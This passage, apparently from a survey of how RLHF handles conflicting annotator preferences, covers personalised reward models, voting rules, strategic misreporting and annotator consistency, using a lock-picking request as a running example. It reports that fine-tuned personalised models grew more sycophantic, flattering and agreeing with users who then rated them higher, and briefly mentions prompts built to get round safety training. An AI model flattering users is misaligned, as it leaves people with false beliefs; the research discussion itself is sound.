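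Siththaranjan and colleagues report that using a low quantile made their reward models less likely to favour harmful replies to prompts designed to get round safety training. Fang and colleagues found that using a low quantile also selected replies that another reward model scored higher. But this rule penalises replies that some people strongly dislike, whether or not they are harmful. If the partial answer weren't an option, the full answer and the refusal would have equally bad lower tails, because each has a group that values it at only 0.10. In style, the rule would avoid any joke or format that a small group hated, even if everyone else enjoyed it.

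### Learning what each user prefers

With a personalised reward model, each padlock annotator could get their favourite reply. The majority would get the full answer and the minority the refusal, for an average value of 0.90. This is well above the 0.58 from giving everyone the full answer, but only slightly above the 0.84 from giving everyone the partial answer. Personalisation therefore helps most when no good compromise exists, as with the long and short necklace answers.

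The simplest method trains a separate reward model on each user's labels, but most users provide too few. Other methods share information between users:

- *Variational preference learning* (VPL) reads several of a user's labelled comparisons and summarises them as a hidden variable, a kind of inferred user type. The reward depends on both the reply and that variable.
- PAL, short for *pluralistic alignment framework*, learns a small set of typical preferences and represents each user as a weighted mixture of them. As *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) notes, the original version stores weights only for users in the training data, so newcomers need another way to get theirs.

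If the types are as distinct as those in the padlock example, one well-chosen comparison can almost identify a user's type. With β = 5, annotators hesitate over small differences but rarely over large ones, so someone who prefers the full answer to the refusal has a 99% chance of belonging to the majority. Someone who prefers the partial answer to the full one could belong to either group, because the majority has almost no preference between those two.

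Real users are harder to sort. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often have only 5 to 15 comparisons from each person. Datasets also tend to have many people or many labels per person, but not both. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) used data from 1,287 people in the PRISM dataset, who averaged six conversations each, and from only 40 annotators in a Reddit summary dataset, who labelled about 3,750 pairs each.

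### Results with real annotators

PRISM is the main source of evidence about individual preferences. It records how 1,500 people in 75 countries rated replies to their own prompts. Ryan and colleagues compared personalised reward models on PRISM and on votes from Chatbot Arena. They kept only prompts that seemed suitable for personalisation and pairs of replies on which LLM judges disagreed. The table shows how often models built on Llama 3.1 8B correctly predicted a user's choice.

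| Reward model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| VPL | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry model | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Pooled model with a written description of the user | 67.3% | 63.1% |

Ryan and colleagues trained the pooled model on much more data, including pairs that the benchmark's filters removed, which gave it an advantage. Even so, the result suggests that training on many people's preferences can be more useful than a handful of labels from the user. *PEBS* (2026) reports a similar 64.0% for a pooled model tested on PRISM participants whose labels it was not trained on. In *EXACT* (2026), reward models adapted separately to ten PRISM participants, with about 20 pairs each, scored between 50% and 59%.

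More labels from each user don't help every method. *LoRe* (2025) reports that its own method improved steadily as the number of examples grew, while VPL and PAL barely improved because their summaries of the user hardly changed.

Some datasets also leave little to personalise. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, studied the five most active annotators in a set of Reddit summaries. These annotators disagreed on 49% of pairs, yet the majority label matched each person's own choice 81–87% of the time. Dong and colleagues think people probably agree with their own earlier choices no more than 90% of the time, which would leave at most nine percentage points to gain over the majority label. The gaps between methods were much larger on simulated users designed to disagree.

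The most direct test asked people to use models trained on their own preferences. For their experiment, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 PRISM participants two years after they had given their ratings. Without knowing which was which, each participant talked to four versions of Llama: the original, one with a description of the user in its prompt, one fine-tuned on everyone's pooled preferences, and one fine-tuned to individuals. The individual version represents each person by a learned vector, which is a weighted mixture of components shared by all users. Its loss is

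α × (loss using the person's own vector) + (1 − α) × (loss using a generic vector),

so the model also learns what users have in common. The method is a personalised form of direct preference optimisation.

On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled version 4.33 points above the original model and the individual version 5.78 points above it. Pooling therefore achieved about three quarters of the individual version's gain, and the further 1.46 points from personalisation were small but statistically significant. When participants ranked the models after full conversations, the difference between the pooled and individual versions wasn't significant. The model with a written description of the user did worse than the original, largely because its replies were shorter.

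This is better evidence than an accuracy score on old labels, since people judged new conversations. It may still underestimate the benefit for style, because the replies in the PRISM training data had a 50-word target, so a model had little chance to learn who likes long answers. Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Even after reading the participant's real conversations, it picked their favourite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Large gains with simulated users are therefore weak evidence that real users would benefit.

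Personalisation is also difficult to judge. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.3 between human ratings of personalised replies and the scores of reward models trained to predict those ratings. Trained annotators also agreed only moderately, and the paper suggests that users should ideally judge the replies personalised for them.

### Harm to people who gave no label

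Helpfulness and style mainly affect the person who asked, but the risk from a lock-picking guide falls mostly on the owner of the storage unit, who has no say in the reply. A user's weight on harmlessness reflects how much that user cares about the owner's loss, but doesn't give the user authority to accept that loss on the owner's behalf. Fully personalising the reward would also give the most dangerous replies to the users who care least about harm, including any thieves.

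A higher average value can hide an increase in harm. In the padlock example, giving everyone their favourite reply instead of the partial answer raises average value from 0.84 to 0.90, but it also raises average harm from 0.1 to 0.6, because 60% of users now get the full lock-picking guide.

Supporters of personalisation generally accept that it needs limits. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that aggregation is only a temporary solution, but that personalised systems should be "bounded enough to preserve universal standards". Ryan and colleagues recommend checking personalised replies against strictly enforced ethical guidelines. There is some evidence that such checks are necessary. Dong and colleagues found that adapting reward models to individuals could reduce their performance on safety and reasoning tests by up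 to 20%, although they used simulated preferences.

One way to set the limit is to let only the style weight v vary:

reward for a user = shared reward for helpfulness and harmlessness + v × style.

The developer can also rule out seriously harmful replies before adding the style term, so that a user's strong preference for detail can't outweigh the danger. Information about the user could still affect the shared part of the reward. If there is good evidence that someone is a locksmith, the full answer is less likely to help a thief, whatever weight the locksmith puts on harmlessness. Harm that falls only on the user is less clear-cut, because adults can accept some risks for themselves, but a person in crisis may not be able to make that choice.

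Learning the shared part from users' labels doesn't remove the problem. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) shows that a pooled reward learns a safety preference that all users share, but also learns the majority's other preferences. The padlock annotators share no such safety preference, because 60% of them prefer the full answer to both safer replies. Someone other than the individual user has to decide how much protection the storage unit's owner gets.

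Users' control over style also needs limits. Kirk and colleagues found that both fine-tuned models were more sycophantic (they flattered users and agreed with them more) than the models without that training, and that participants rated conversations higher when they contained more of this behaviour. A preference for short answers or bulleted lists does the user little harm, but a preference for agreement can leave the user with false beliefs, and other people may suffer if the user acts on them.

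## The case for settling contested cases by an explicit rule

When labels conflict, every way of combining them favours some annotators over others. A majority vote favours the larger group, and a weighted sum favours people who share the developer's weights. Supporters of an explicit rule conclude that developers can't avoid choosing whom to favour, so they should choose deliberately and publish their choice. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision, can help developers decide who gives feedback, what kind of feedback they give and how to combine it.

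Social choice theory doesn't identify a single best rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking always meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Choosing a rule therefore means deciding which condition to give up.

### Choices hidden in the training set-up

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much such choices change a model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways.

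| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity compared with no fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Use the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information about safety. The fairest comparison is between averaging and majority voting, since both combine a reply's ratings into a single rating. The set of replies with unanimous ratings was much smaller, because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of replies, so its weak result may mostly reflect a lack of data. The rating scale also made a difference, as five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 and a binary version that dropped neutral answers reduced it by 0.198.

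The choice of raters had smaller effects. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's, about half the difference between averaging and majority voting. Training on ratings from liberal rather than conservative participants increased emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on ratings from White rather than Black participants increased it by 0.046. Conservative and Black participants had rated the same replies as more emotionally aware, so training on their ratings presumably changed the models less.

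A decision that looks like data cleaning can therefore matter more than a change of raters. But the researchers chose lower toxicity as the goal and used GPT-4o-mini to score the trained models, so the experiment doesn't show which model the raters would have preferred.

### Nash learning as a game between two models

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, want a rule that respects majorities. In their example, two people rank red first, green second and blue third, while three rank blue first, red second and green third. Three of the five people prefer blue, but red wins more pairwise comparisons (7, against 6 for blue and 2 for green), so a pooled reward puts red first.

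One proposed voting rule, *maximal lotteries*, gives each option a probability, chosen so that no other set of probabilities would win more than half of the comparisons against it. An option that beats every other option head to head gets a probability of one.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, had already described a way to train a chat model towards this result. Training works as follows:

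1. Train a preference model that reads two replies together and predicts the share of people who would prefer the first.
2. Have the chat model write one reply and an opponent write another.
3. Use the predicted share as the chat model's reward, and update the model.
4. Repeat with a new opponent, for example a blend of the current chat model and the original one.

The target is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its replies. The preference model compares two replies directly, so unlike a single score per reply, it can represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

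In the padlock example, suppose annotators always pick the reply they value more. Against a chat model that always gives the full answer, an opponent wins 40% of comparisons if it gives the partial answer or refuses, and half if it also gives the full answer. Always giving the full answer is therefore the equilibrium.

Any rule that elects the majority's first choice gives the same result. A different voting rule helps the minority here only if it uses strength of preference or group membership. Annotators' hesitation can provide some information about strength of preference. With β = 5, as in the case for pooling, the partial answer beats the full one by 63 to 37 and the refusal by 78 to 22, so Nash learning selects it.

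Nash learning is also unaffected by some accidents of sampling that change a pooled reward. With firm choices, extra paraphrases of the partial answer wouldn't change the result, because the full answer would still beat each of them by 60 to 40. Halpern and colleagues note that exact duplicates never change a maximal lottery, although near-duplicates can. This stability doesn't always help the minority. Adding the vague warning about tampering with locks moved the partial answer to first place under pooling, but it wouldn't do so under Nash learning.

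Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the colour example by training a small model on 2,048 synthetic comparisons. With ordinary RLHF, the model almost always answered red when green was an option and blue when it wasn't. With a method related to Nash learning, it answered blue in both cases. This confirms the theory for one-word answers, but it doesn't show that blue is the better choice. Two of the five people rank blue last, and nobody ranks red last.

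Maximal lotteries spread probability over several replies only when majorities form a cycle or tie. Munos and colleagues give an example with three replies and three types of people, each of whom cares about only one of the three possible comparisons. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium gives the replies probabilities of 30%, 35% and 35%. A model trained on a pooled reward without a penalty for drifting would always give the same reply. But if 51% of users prefer a long necklace answer and 49% a short one, Nash learning without a penalty also gives the long answer every time, so the minority never gets the answer it prefers.

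### Protecting the worst-served group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed raising the reward of whichever group a model serves worst. Their method uses several reward models. It assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's labels, refits each reward model on its own annotators' labels, and repeats both steps. During reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the chat model to raise that reward.

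The partial padlock answer scores 0.81 with the worse-off group, while the full answer and the refusal each score only 0.10 with one of the groups. Max-min therefore selects the partial answer if the model must always give the same reply. If the model can vary its replies, the best policy is to give the partial answer ten times in eleven and the full answer once, which raises both groups to 0.82. This is an odd result for a safety question, because the model would occasionally give out the lock-picking guide to even up the groups' satisfaction.

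In one experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play two groups of annotators with different preferences. When the majority was ten times as large as the minority, a single reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. The table shows how often the trained chat models beat the starting model in that experiment.

| Training | Win rate by the majority's preferences | Win rate by the minority's preferences |
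|---|---|---|
| Single reward, groups of equal size | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, majority ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The minority's improvement didn't make results worse for the majority. But GPT-4 was also the judge, the test had only 50 prompts, and the method sorted every simulated user correctly within four rounds. Real groups are less distinct. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within groups defined by gender, politics or ethnicity, and found a Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa) of only 0.33 to 0.44. A rule that protects "conservatives" or "women" as a group may therefore serve many members of that group poorly.

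A max-min rule protects a group regardless of its size. If 99% of padlock annotators put helpfulness first, the rule would still choose the partial answer when limited to one reply, and each of them would lose 0.09 so that the other 1% don't lose 0.79. The developer must also decide which groups count, because splitting a group can create a new worst-served minority.

Max-min also requires a common scale for comparing groups, which preference labels don't provide. Adding 0.8 to all of the minority's padlock values wouldn't change its labels, but it would make the full answer worth 0.90 to both groups. Max-min would then select the full answer over the partial one, which the majority values at 0.81. The developer has to choose the zero point for each group, and this choice can change which answer max-min selects.

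Publishing the rule "we maximise the minimum" gives outsiders less information than it seems to. *MPO* (2025) relates max-min to a weighted sum of rewards whose weights make the total as low as possible. These weights depend on the model's current performance, so a developer can't simply publish a fixed weight for each group.

### Asking what people would accept

A developer can also change the question and ask annotators to mark every reply they find acceptable. This reveals a little about strength of preference without requiring precise ratings. Suppose the padlock annotators accept any reply worth at least 0.5 to them. Then everyone accepts the partial answer, 60% accept the full answer and 40% accept the refusal. The partial answer wins even if the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group.

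For *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected judgments of this kind from 20 Malaysian participants. Three people judged three replies to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of prompts, at least two replies had majority support, so a rule that keeps one winner would discard at least one reply that most judges supported. Historical background can make several answers reasonable. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore.

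That 79% figure alone doesn't show that each accepted reply reflects a coherent local view. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 replies they judged, or 65%. If each judgment had been an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. The study does show that people often accept several replies, but the participants' written explanations are better evidence that those replies reflect shared viewpoints.

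### Why annotators might misreport

Once people know the rule, they may be able to get a result they prefer by giving false labels. In the padlock example with firm choices, honest labels give the full answer a Borda count of 0.60 and the partial answer 0.50, so the full answer wins. The minority values the full answer at 0.10, the partial answer at 0.89 and the refusal at 0.90. If its members all falsely label the partial answer as better than the refusal, the partial answer beats the refusal every time and its Borda count rises to 0.70. The partial answer then wins, and each member of the minority gets 0.89 instead of 0.10.

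The lie works even if only slightly more than half of the minority tells it. The majority can respond by claiming to prefer the refusal to the partial answer, which puts the full answer first again. The developer would then have a dataset in which both groups misreported their preference between the partial answer and the refusal.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a training method as strategyproof if no labeller can expect to get a model they prefer by misrepresenting their preferences. A weaker version allows a small gain from lying. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that any voting rule that doesn't use chance and can elect three or more options is either a dictatorship or, in some situations, gives someone a reason to vote dishonestly.

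Misreporting is probably a minor risk with contractors who label unrelated pairs and never see the result. The risk is greater when a developer publishes the rule and invites the public to take part, since organised groups then have a reason to misreport and a way to coordinate. Asking for strength of preference adds another incentive to misreport. Under max-min, for example, the padlock majority could claim that the partial answer was worth only 0.05 to it, and the partial answer would lose its lead.

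### Written policies for borderline requests

A written policy can settle a contested case without a vote. OpenAI first published its policy, the *Model Spec*, in 2024 and has revised it several times. The first version included two examples close to the padlock request. The model should refuse a user who wants tips for getting away with shoplifting, but it should describe common methods to a shopkeeper who wants to prevent theft, even though some people could misuse the information. In such cases the user's stated purpose can decide the reply, but the padlock user has given none.

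The 2025 versions of the *Model Spec* also cover clarifying questions, telling the model to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking for more information. If one interpretation is much more likely than the others, the model should usually answer and may state its assumption. For the question about getting to Cambridge, it might list trains from London and mention that it assumed the user meant Cambridge in England. The policy doesn't set a threshold for how much more likely England has to be, so people who put its probability at 60% and 80% could still disagree about whether to ask.

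The new constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies mainly on judgment, apart from a short list of absolute prohibitions. For a borderline request, it suggests imagining the same message from a thousand different users and choosing the reply that works best as a policy for all of them. The model should withhold some information even if only a tiny fraction of those users would misuse it, because the information is so dangerous, but it can give information that does little harm even if many of them have bad intentions.

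In the padlock case, this test counts both the people who have lost a key and the owners whose units a thief might open. It therefore includes people who gave no label, unlike the voting rules above. But the two groups of annotators could agree on the number of thieves and still disagree on how many tenants must be helped to justify one burglary.

Written principles can guide human annotators or replace some of them. In the original version of Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people labelled helpfulness, while a language model labelled harmlessness by comparing replies against written principles. A model can apply the same principles to millions of comparisons, and the developer can revise them without hiring new annotators. Ali and colleagues object that fixing principles in advance bypasses human disagreement and may impose a narrow set of values.

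### Public input into the text

One response is to let the public help write the principles. Researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project did this with about 1,000 American adults in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI system should behave and could add their own. The researchers removed duplicates, combined similar statements and turned those with broad support into a constitution.

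About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. A model trained on it was about as helpful and harmless as one trained on Anthropic's version, and showed less social bias on a standard test.

The method favoured statements with support across the main opinion groups, so it left out many on which the groups disagreed. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it does little to resolve cases like the padlock, where people disagree about how to weigh one widely shared value against another. Almost everyone could endorse "be helpful" and "avoid harm" and still disagree about which reply is best.

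In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to compare several replies to value-laden prompts and explain their choices, then checked the results against its *Model Spec*. Participants mostly agreed with the spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes and declined others. Ranking actual replies forces people to make trade-offs that general principles can hide, though OpenAI still chose the prompts and decided which objections to accept.

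Interviews are another option. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model helps people identify the values that matter to them in a particular situation. The process collects reasons as well as votes, and combines the answers into a target that participants endorse. The developer still has to decide whom to interview and which situations to discuss.

### Who sets the weights

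Critics say that a written rule only moves the choice of weights from the annotators to the people who write the rule. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is itself made by combining people's preferences. Public input doesn't remove the rule writers' power, because the organisers choose the participants, the questions and the threshold for agreement.

Defenders of an explicit rule accept much of this criticism but reply, as they do about annotation guidelines, that outsiders can object to a published standard. For example, a storage company could object to a policy that allows lock-picking guides, or a tenant to one that forbids them.

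The reply is strongest when the policy includes worked cases. "Balance helpfulness against potential harm" is public, but both groups in the padlock case could claim to follow it. Outsiders can test a more specific rule, such as one saying that the model should explain how a tenant can prove ownership but shouldn't explain lock-picking without further context. They can send the request to the model and see whether it follows the rule, and they can argue for a different rule even if it does.

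## Are conflicting labels lasting preferences or noise?

A developer can reasonably outvote a dissenting label if the annotator would change it on a second look. If the annotator would give the same label a month later, outvoting it overrules a real preference, and the arguments for separate scores, distributions or an explicit rule become much stronger. The dispute between the error view and the other four views therefore depends partly on how often annotators repeat their own choices.

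Having the same people label a pair twice can distinguish lasting preferences from noise, which comparing labels from different people can't do. In the padlock example, two annotators drawn at random agree 52% of the time about the full answer and the refusal, whether 60% of people firmly prefer one and 40% the other, or everyone chooses at random with those same odds. But when the same people label the pair again, those with firm preferences repeat their choice every time, while those choosing at random repeat it only 52% of the time.

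Suppose each person leans one way on each pair and follows that leaning equally reliably. Let W be how often a person repeats their own choice, and B how often two different people agree. Then

share of annotator pairs with opposite leanings = (W − B) / (2W − 1).

For the firm annotators, this gives (1 − 0.52)/1 = 0.48, which is the chance that two annotators drawn at random come from different groups. For the coin-tossers, W equals B, so the share is zero. The formula gives only a rough estimate for real annotators, because they are more reliable on some pairs than on others.

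A low W doesn't prove that people have no preference. Someone who picks A three times out of four will repeat their choice only 62.5% of the time, but still has a weak preference for A.

### What divides annotators in two datasets

Zhang and colleagues make the best-known case that most disagreement is more than noise, using individual labels from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref annotators choose a reply or call a tie, and mark a preference as slight or significant. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four annotators on each pair are ordinary crowdworkers and two have a graduate degree in the relevant field. HelpSteer2 annotators score each reply from 1 to 5, so Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a significant one.

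| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of replies | About 10,000 | About 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3–5 |
| Diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

These rates don't rule out noise. If four annotators all held the same view and each mislabeled 12% of pairs by accident, they would still fail to agree unanimously on 40% of pairs (ignoring ties and strength of preference). Producing a kappa as low as MultiPref's would take an error rate of roughly 24%, and annotators would then contradict themselves on about 37% of the pairs they labeled twice.

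Zhang and colleagues therefore developed a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 divided pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each. The table shows the share of divided pairs to which each cause applies.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
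| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over one pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to about 160%. For example, a long reply with headings may differ from a short paragraph in both length and format. The refusal categories also overlap, because some describe why a model refused and others describe what the annotator compared the refusal with. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset built to test harmlessness, which probably explains why disputes over refusals are more common there.

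Annotators who want the same thing can disagree when a request is underspecified. For example, one user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In the first reply, the model described itself as a robust and scalable server. In the second, it printed a command prompt and waited for input. The user could have meant either.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotator error, and that factors such as length, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements. Direct conflicts between answering and refusing account for only 5% of the MultiPref pairs that annotators disagreed on, or about 2% of all pairs, whereas length is a factor in about 15% of all pairs.

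### Why a plausible reason is not enough

The researchers assigned these causes after reading the replies, without asking the annotators for their reasons. Two coders agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, under a strict test that required them to name exactly the same set of causes for a pair. The researchers therefore often saw the same possible reasons for a split, but the annotators may have had others.

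The list also has no category for an annotator who misread or clicked the wrong button. "Errors" covers mistakes in the replies, such as false statements, which some annotators may notice and others miss. If carelessness caused a disagreement, the researchers would still attribute it to something like length or format, because two model replies nearly always differ in one of them. To show that length divides people, the researchers would also need to code pairs on which annotators agreed. If the replies differ noticeably in length in 38% of those pairs too, the same figure for divided pairs is not evidence that length causes disagreement.

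The percentages are also uncertain, because a share of 20% in a random sample of 50 to 100 pairs has a margin of error of about 8 to 11 percentage points.

The taxonomy weakens the claim that disagreement is just sloppiness, since a thoughtful person could defend either choice in many of the examples. But a defensible preference may still be temporary. The same person might prefer the 53-word necklace reply when in a hurry and the 356-word reply when they have more time.

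### Confident scores on divided pairs

In the earlier HelpSteer2 figures, the gap between single-score reward models' scores for two replies is almost as large when annotators are divided as when they agree. Zhang and colleagues' full results also cover milder disagreements and ties.

| Annotators' preferences | Average reward gap |
|---|---|
| Agreement on one reply | 1.57 |
| All diverging preferences | 1.22 |
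| Significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| Agreement on a tie | 0.86 |

The gap between the two replies' reward scores is 85% as large when annotators' preferences are strongly opposed as when they agree. The researchers always subtracted the lower score from the higher, so even an uncertain model would show a positive gap, and the gap for ties is a useful baseline. Some models give one reply a surprisingly high probability even on ties. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie, a large public reward model from the Skywork series gave the reply it scored higher an average probability of 0.76, compared with 0.84 on agreed preferences.

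Training a reward model on every label instead of the combined one lowers its confidence on both divided and agreed pairs. On MultiPref, the average probability for agreed preferences fell from 0.79 to 0.67. Neither kind of model could identify strongly divided pairs, so Zhang and colleagues also trained the distributional models described earlier. An LLM judge named a winner about as often in diverging pairs (73.8%) as in agreed ones (73.1%).

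Zhang and colleagues treat this confidence as a failure, which is right if both sides hold lasting preferences. But if the dissenters missed a mistake, a good reward model should stay confident. The finding shows what happens to a dissenting label in training, but not whether that label was worth keeping.

Ranking chat models may not reveal disagreement between annotators. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that MultiPref's crowdworkers and experts disagreed substantially on individual pairs but ranked the six chat models identically. A reward model learns from the individual pairs, so an identical ranking is weak evidence that the disagreement won't affect it.

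### Evidence that annotators contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues think researchers should check whether labels reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them. They cite Philip Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, in which people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no settled opinion but answered anyway.

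Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in PRISM, where some participants rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. One participant rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which the score for an identical reply from the same model changed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to having no real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to confusion or inattention and one to a genuine but unsettled view.

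These cases were chosen because their ratings conflicted, so they can't show how often people contradict themselves. The paper's broader estimates for PRISM range from 20% of 683 similar pairs to 55% of 43,933 pairs in a robustness check with a wider pool. Even the lower estimate includes some doubtful cases, because only 65 of its 136 conflicts involve identical replies. In the other 71, the annotator may have had good reason to score the replies differently.

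Their main measure of inconsistency uses PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings.

Each random set contains as many prompts as the theme. If someone's ratings for privacy prompts have a variance of 400 and the random sets have an average variance of 800, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the person rates prompts on one theme no more alike than prompts picked at random. The average ratio across annotators was below 1.

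Less consistent annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between a person's inconsistency ratio and their mean harm rating. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that unstable annotators tend to be permissive and that averaging over many people won't remove this bias.

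But the ratio treats any variation within a theme as inconsistency, even when the prompts deserve different ratings. Two of the self-injury prompts ask about household objects, and in one of them the user wants to understand the risks in order to avoid them. The researchers say elsewhere that this prompt should get a lower harm rating. An annotator who follows their advice will have more variance within the theme than one who gives both prompts 95. Strict annotators may therefore look consistent partly because they rate nearly everything on a harmful theme close to 100.

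Filtering out inconsistent annotators also had a smaller effect than Ghafouri and colleagues report, changing the majority harm label for 11% of prompts rather than 18.6%. They repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and labeled the prompt harmful if most ratings were above 50. Drawing only from the consistent half of annotators changed the label for 17 of 150 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. The reported figure apparently adds the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

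Even the 11% doesn't show that the removed labels were noise. The remaining annotators are stricter on average, so removing the others would change the verdict on some borderline prompts even if everyone's views were stable. Random slips would also mostly average out over 150 ratings per person, so the 13-point difference between the two halves looks more like a lasting difference in strictness or in how people use the scale.

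The rewording test is stronger evidence of instability. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, annotators rated the two prompts within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls 100 and a reworded version 0. The average ratings for those two prompts also differed by 15 points, so the wording may have mattered more than the researchers thought. A change in someone's harm rating also doesn't necessarily reverse their choice between two replies.

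Ghafouri and colleagues couldn't use age, politics or personality to predict who would have a high ratio. The ratio also varied more between themes than between people, so screening out a few unreliable annotators probably wouldn't fix the problem.

### What happens when people choose again

The most direct evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use remembered personal details. Participants compared two replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one that used such details and one that didn't. Three days later, ten of the participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

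| First judgment | Preferred the same reply again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

In some ways this was an easy test. The participants were judging answers to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess what another user wanted, and the researchers had chosen pairs of replies that differed substantially. Participants still failed to repeat nearly a third of their choices, though some of those choices may have changed only to "about the same" rather than to the other reply.

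Strong preferences seem to last better than slight ones. If so, that supports pooling, which relies on people hesitating more when they care less strongly. But with so few judgments, the difference could be chance. The overall rate is also uncertain, with a plausible range of about 57% to 79% even before we account for all 75 judgments coming from ten people.

If annotators repeat their own labels 68% of the time, each label would match the person's own leaning about 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with identical leanings would then disagree on 32% of pairs. Annotators in other studies don't disagree much more than that. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, reports 67.0% agreement between each annotator and the others. The earlier agreement figures for overall judgments were 72.6% for InstructGPT's screened labellers and 61.65% for Safe RLHF's crowdworkers.

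Putting the Safe RLHF figure and the 68% repeat rate into the formula gives an estimate that about 18% of annotator pairs lean in opposite directions. The estimate ranges from zero to about 30% across the repeat rate's margin of error. The two figures also come from different people doing different tasks, so the calculation mainly shows that a repeat test of this size can settle very little.

Another study points towards lasting differences. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people how similar two replies were. Different annotators agreed only modestly about overall similarity (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.373), but annotators were highly consistent with their own earlier judgments when they saw a pair again after a substantial delay, with the replies in reverse order. We would expect this pattern if annotators had stable personal standards. However, judging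 similarity may be easier to repeat than choosing a favourite, because it doesn't require a trade-off between several qualities.

For other labelling tasks, Xu and Jurgens cite studies that link lenient ratings to personality traits such as agreeableness, and judgments of offensiveness to people's moral values. If those traits and values are stable, some of the resulting disagreement should be stable too.

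### Whether annotators agree on each quality

The padlock example assumes that people agree on how helpful and harmless each reply is and differ only in how they weigh the two. MultiPref allows a partial test of this assumption because its annotators also record which reply is more helpful, more truthful and more harmless. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used these ratings to predict each annotator's overall choice.

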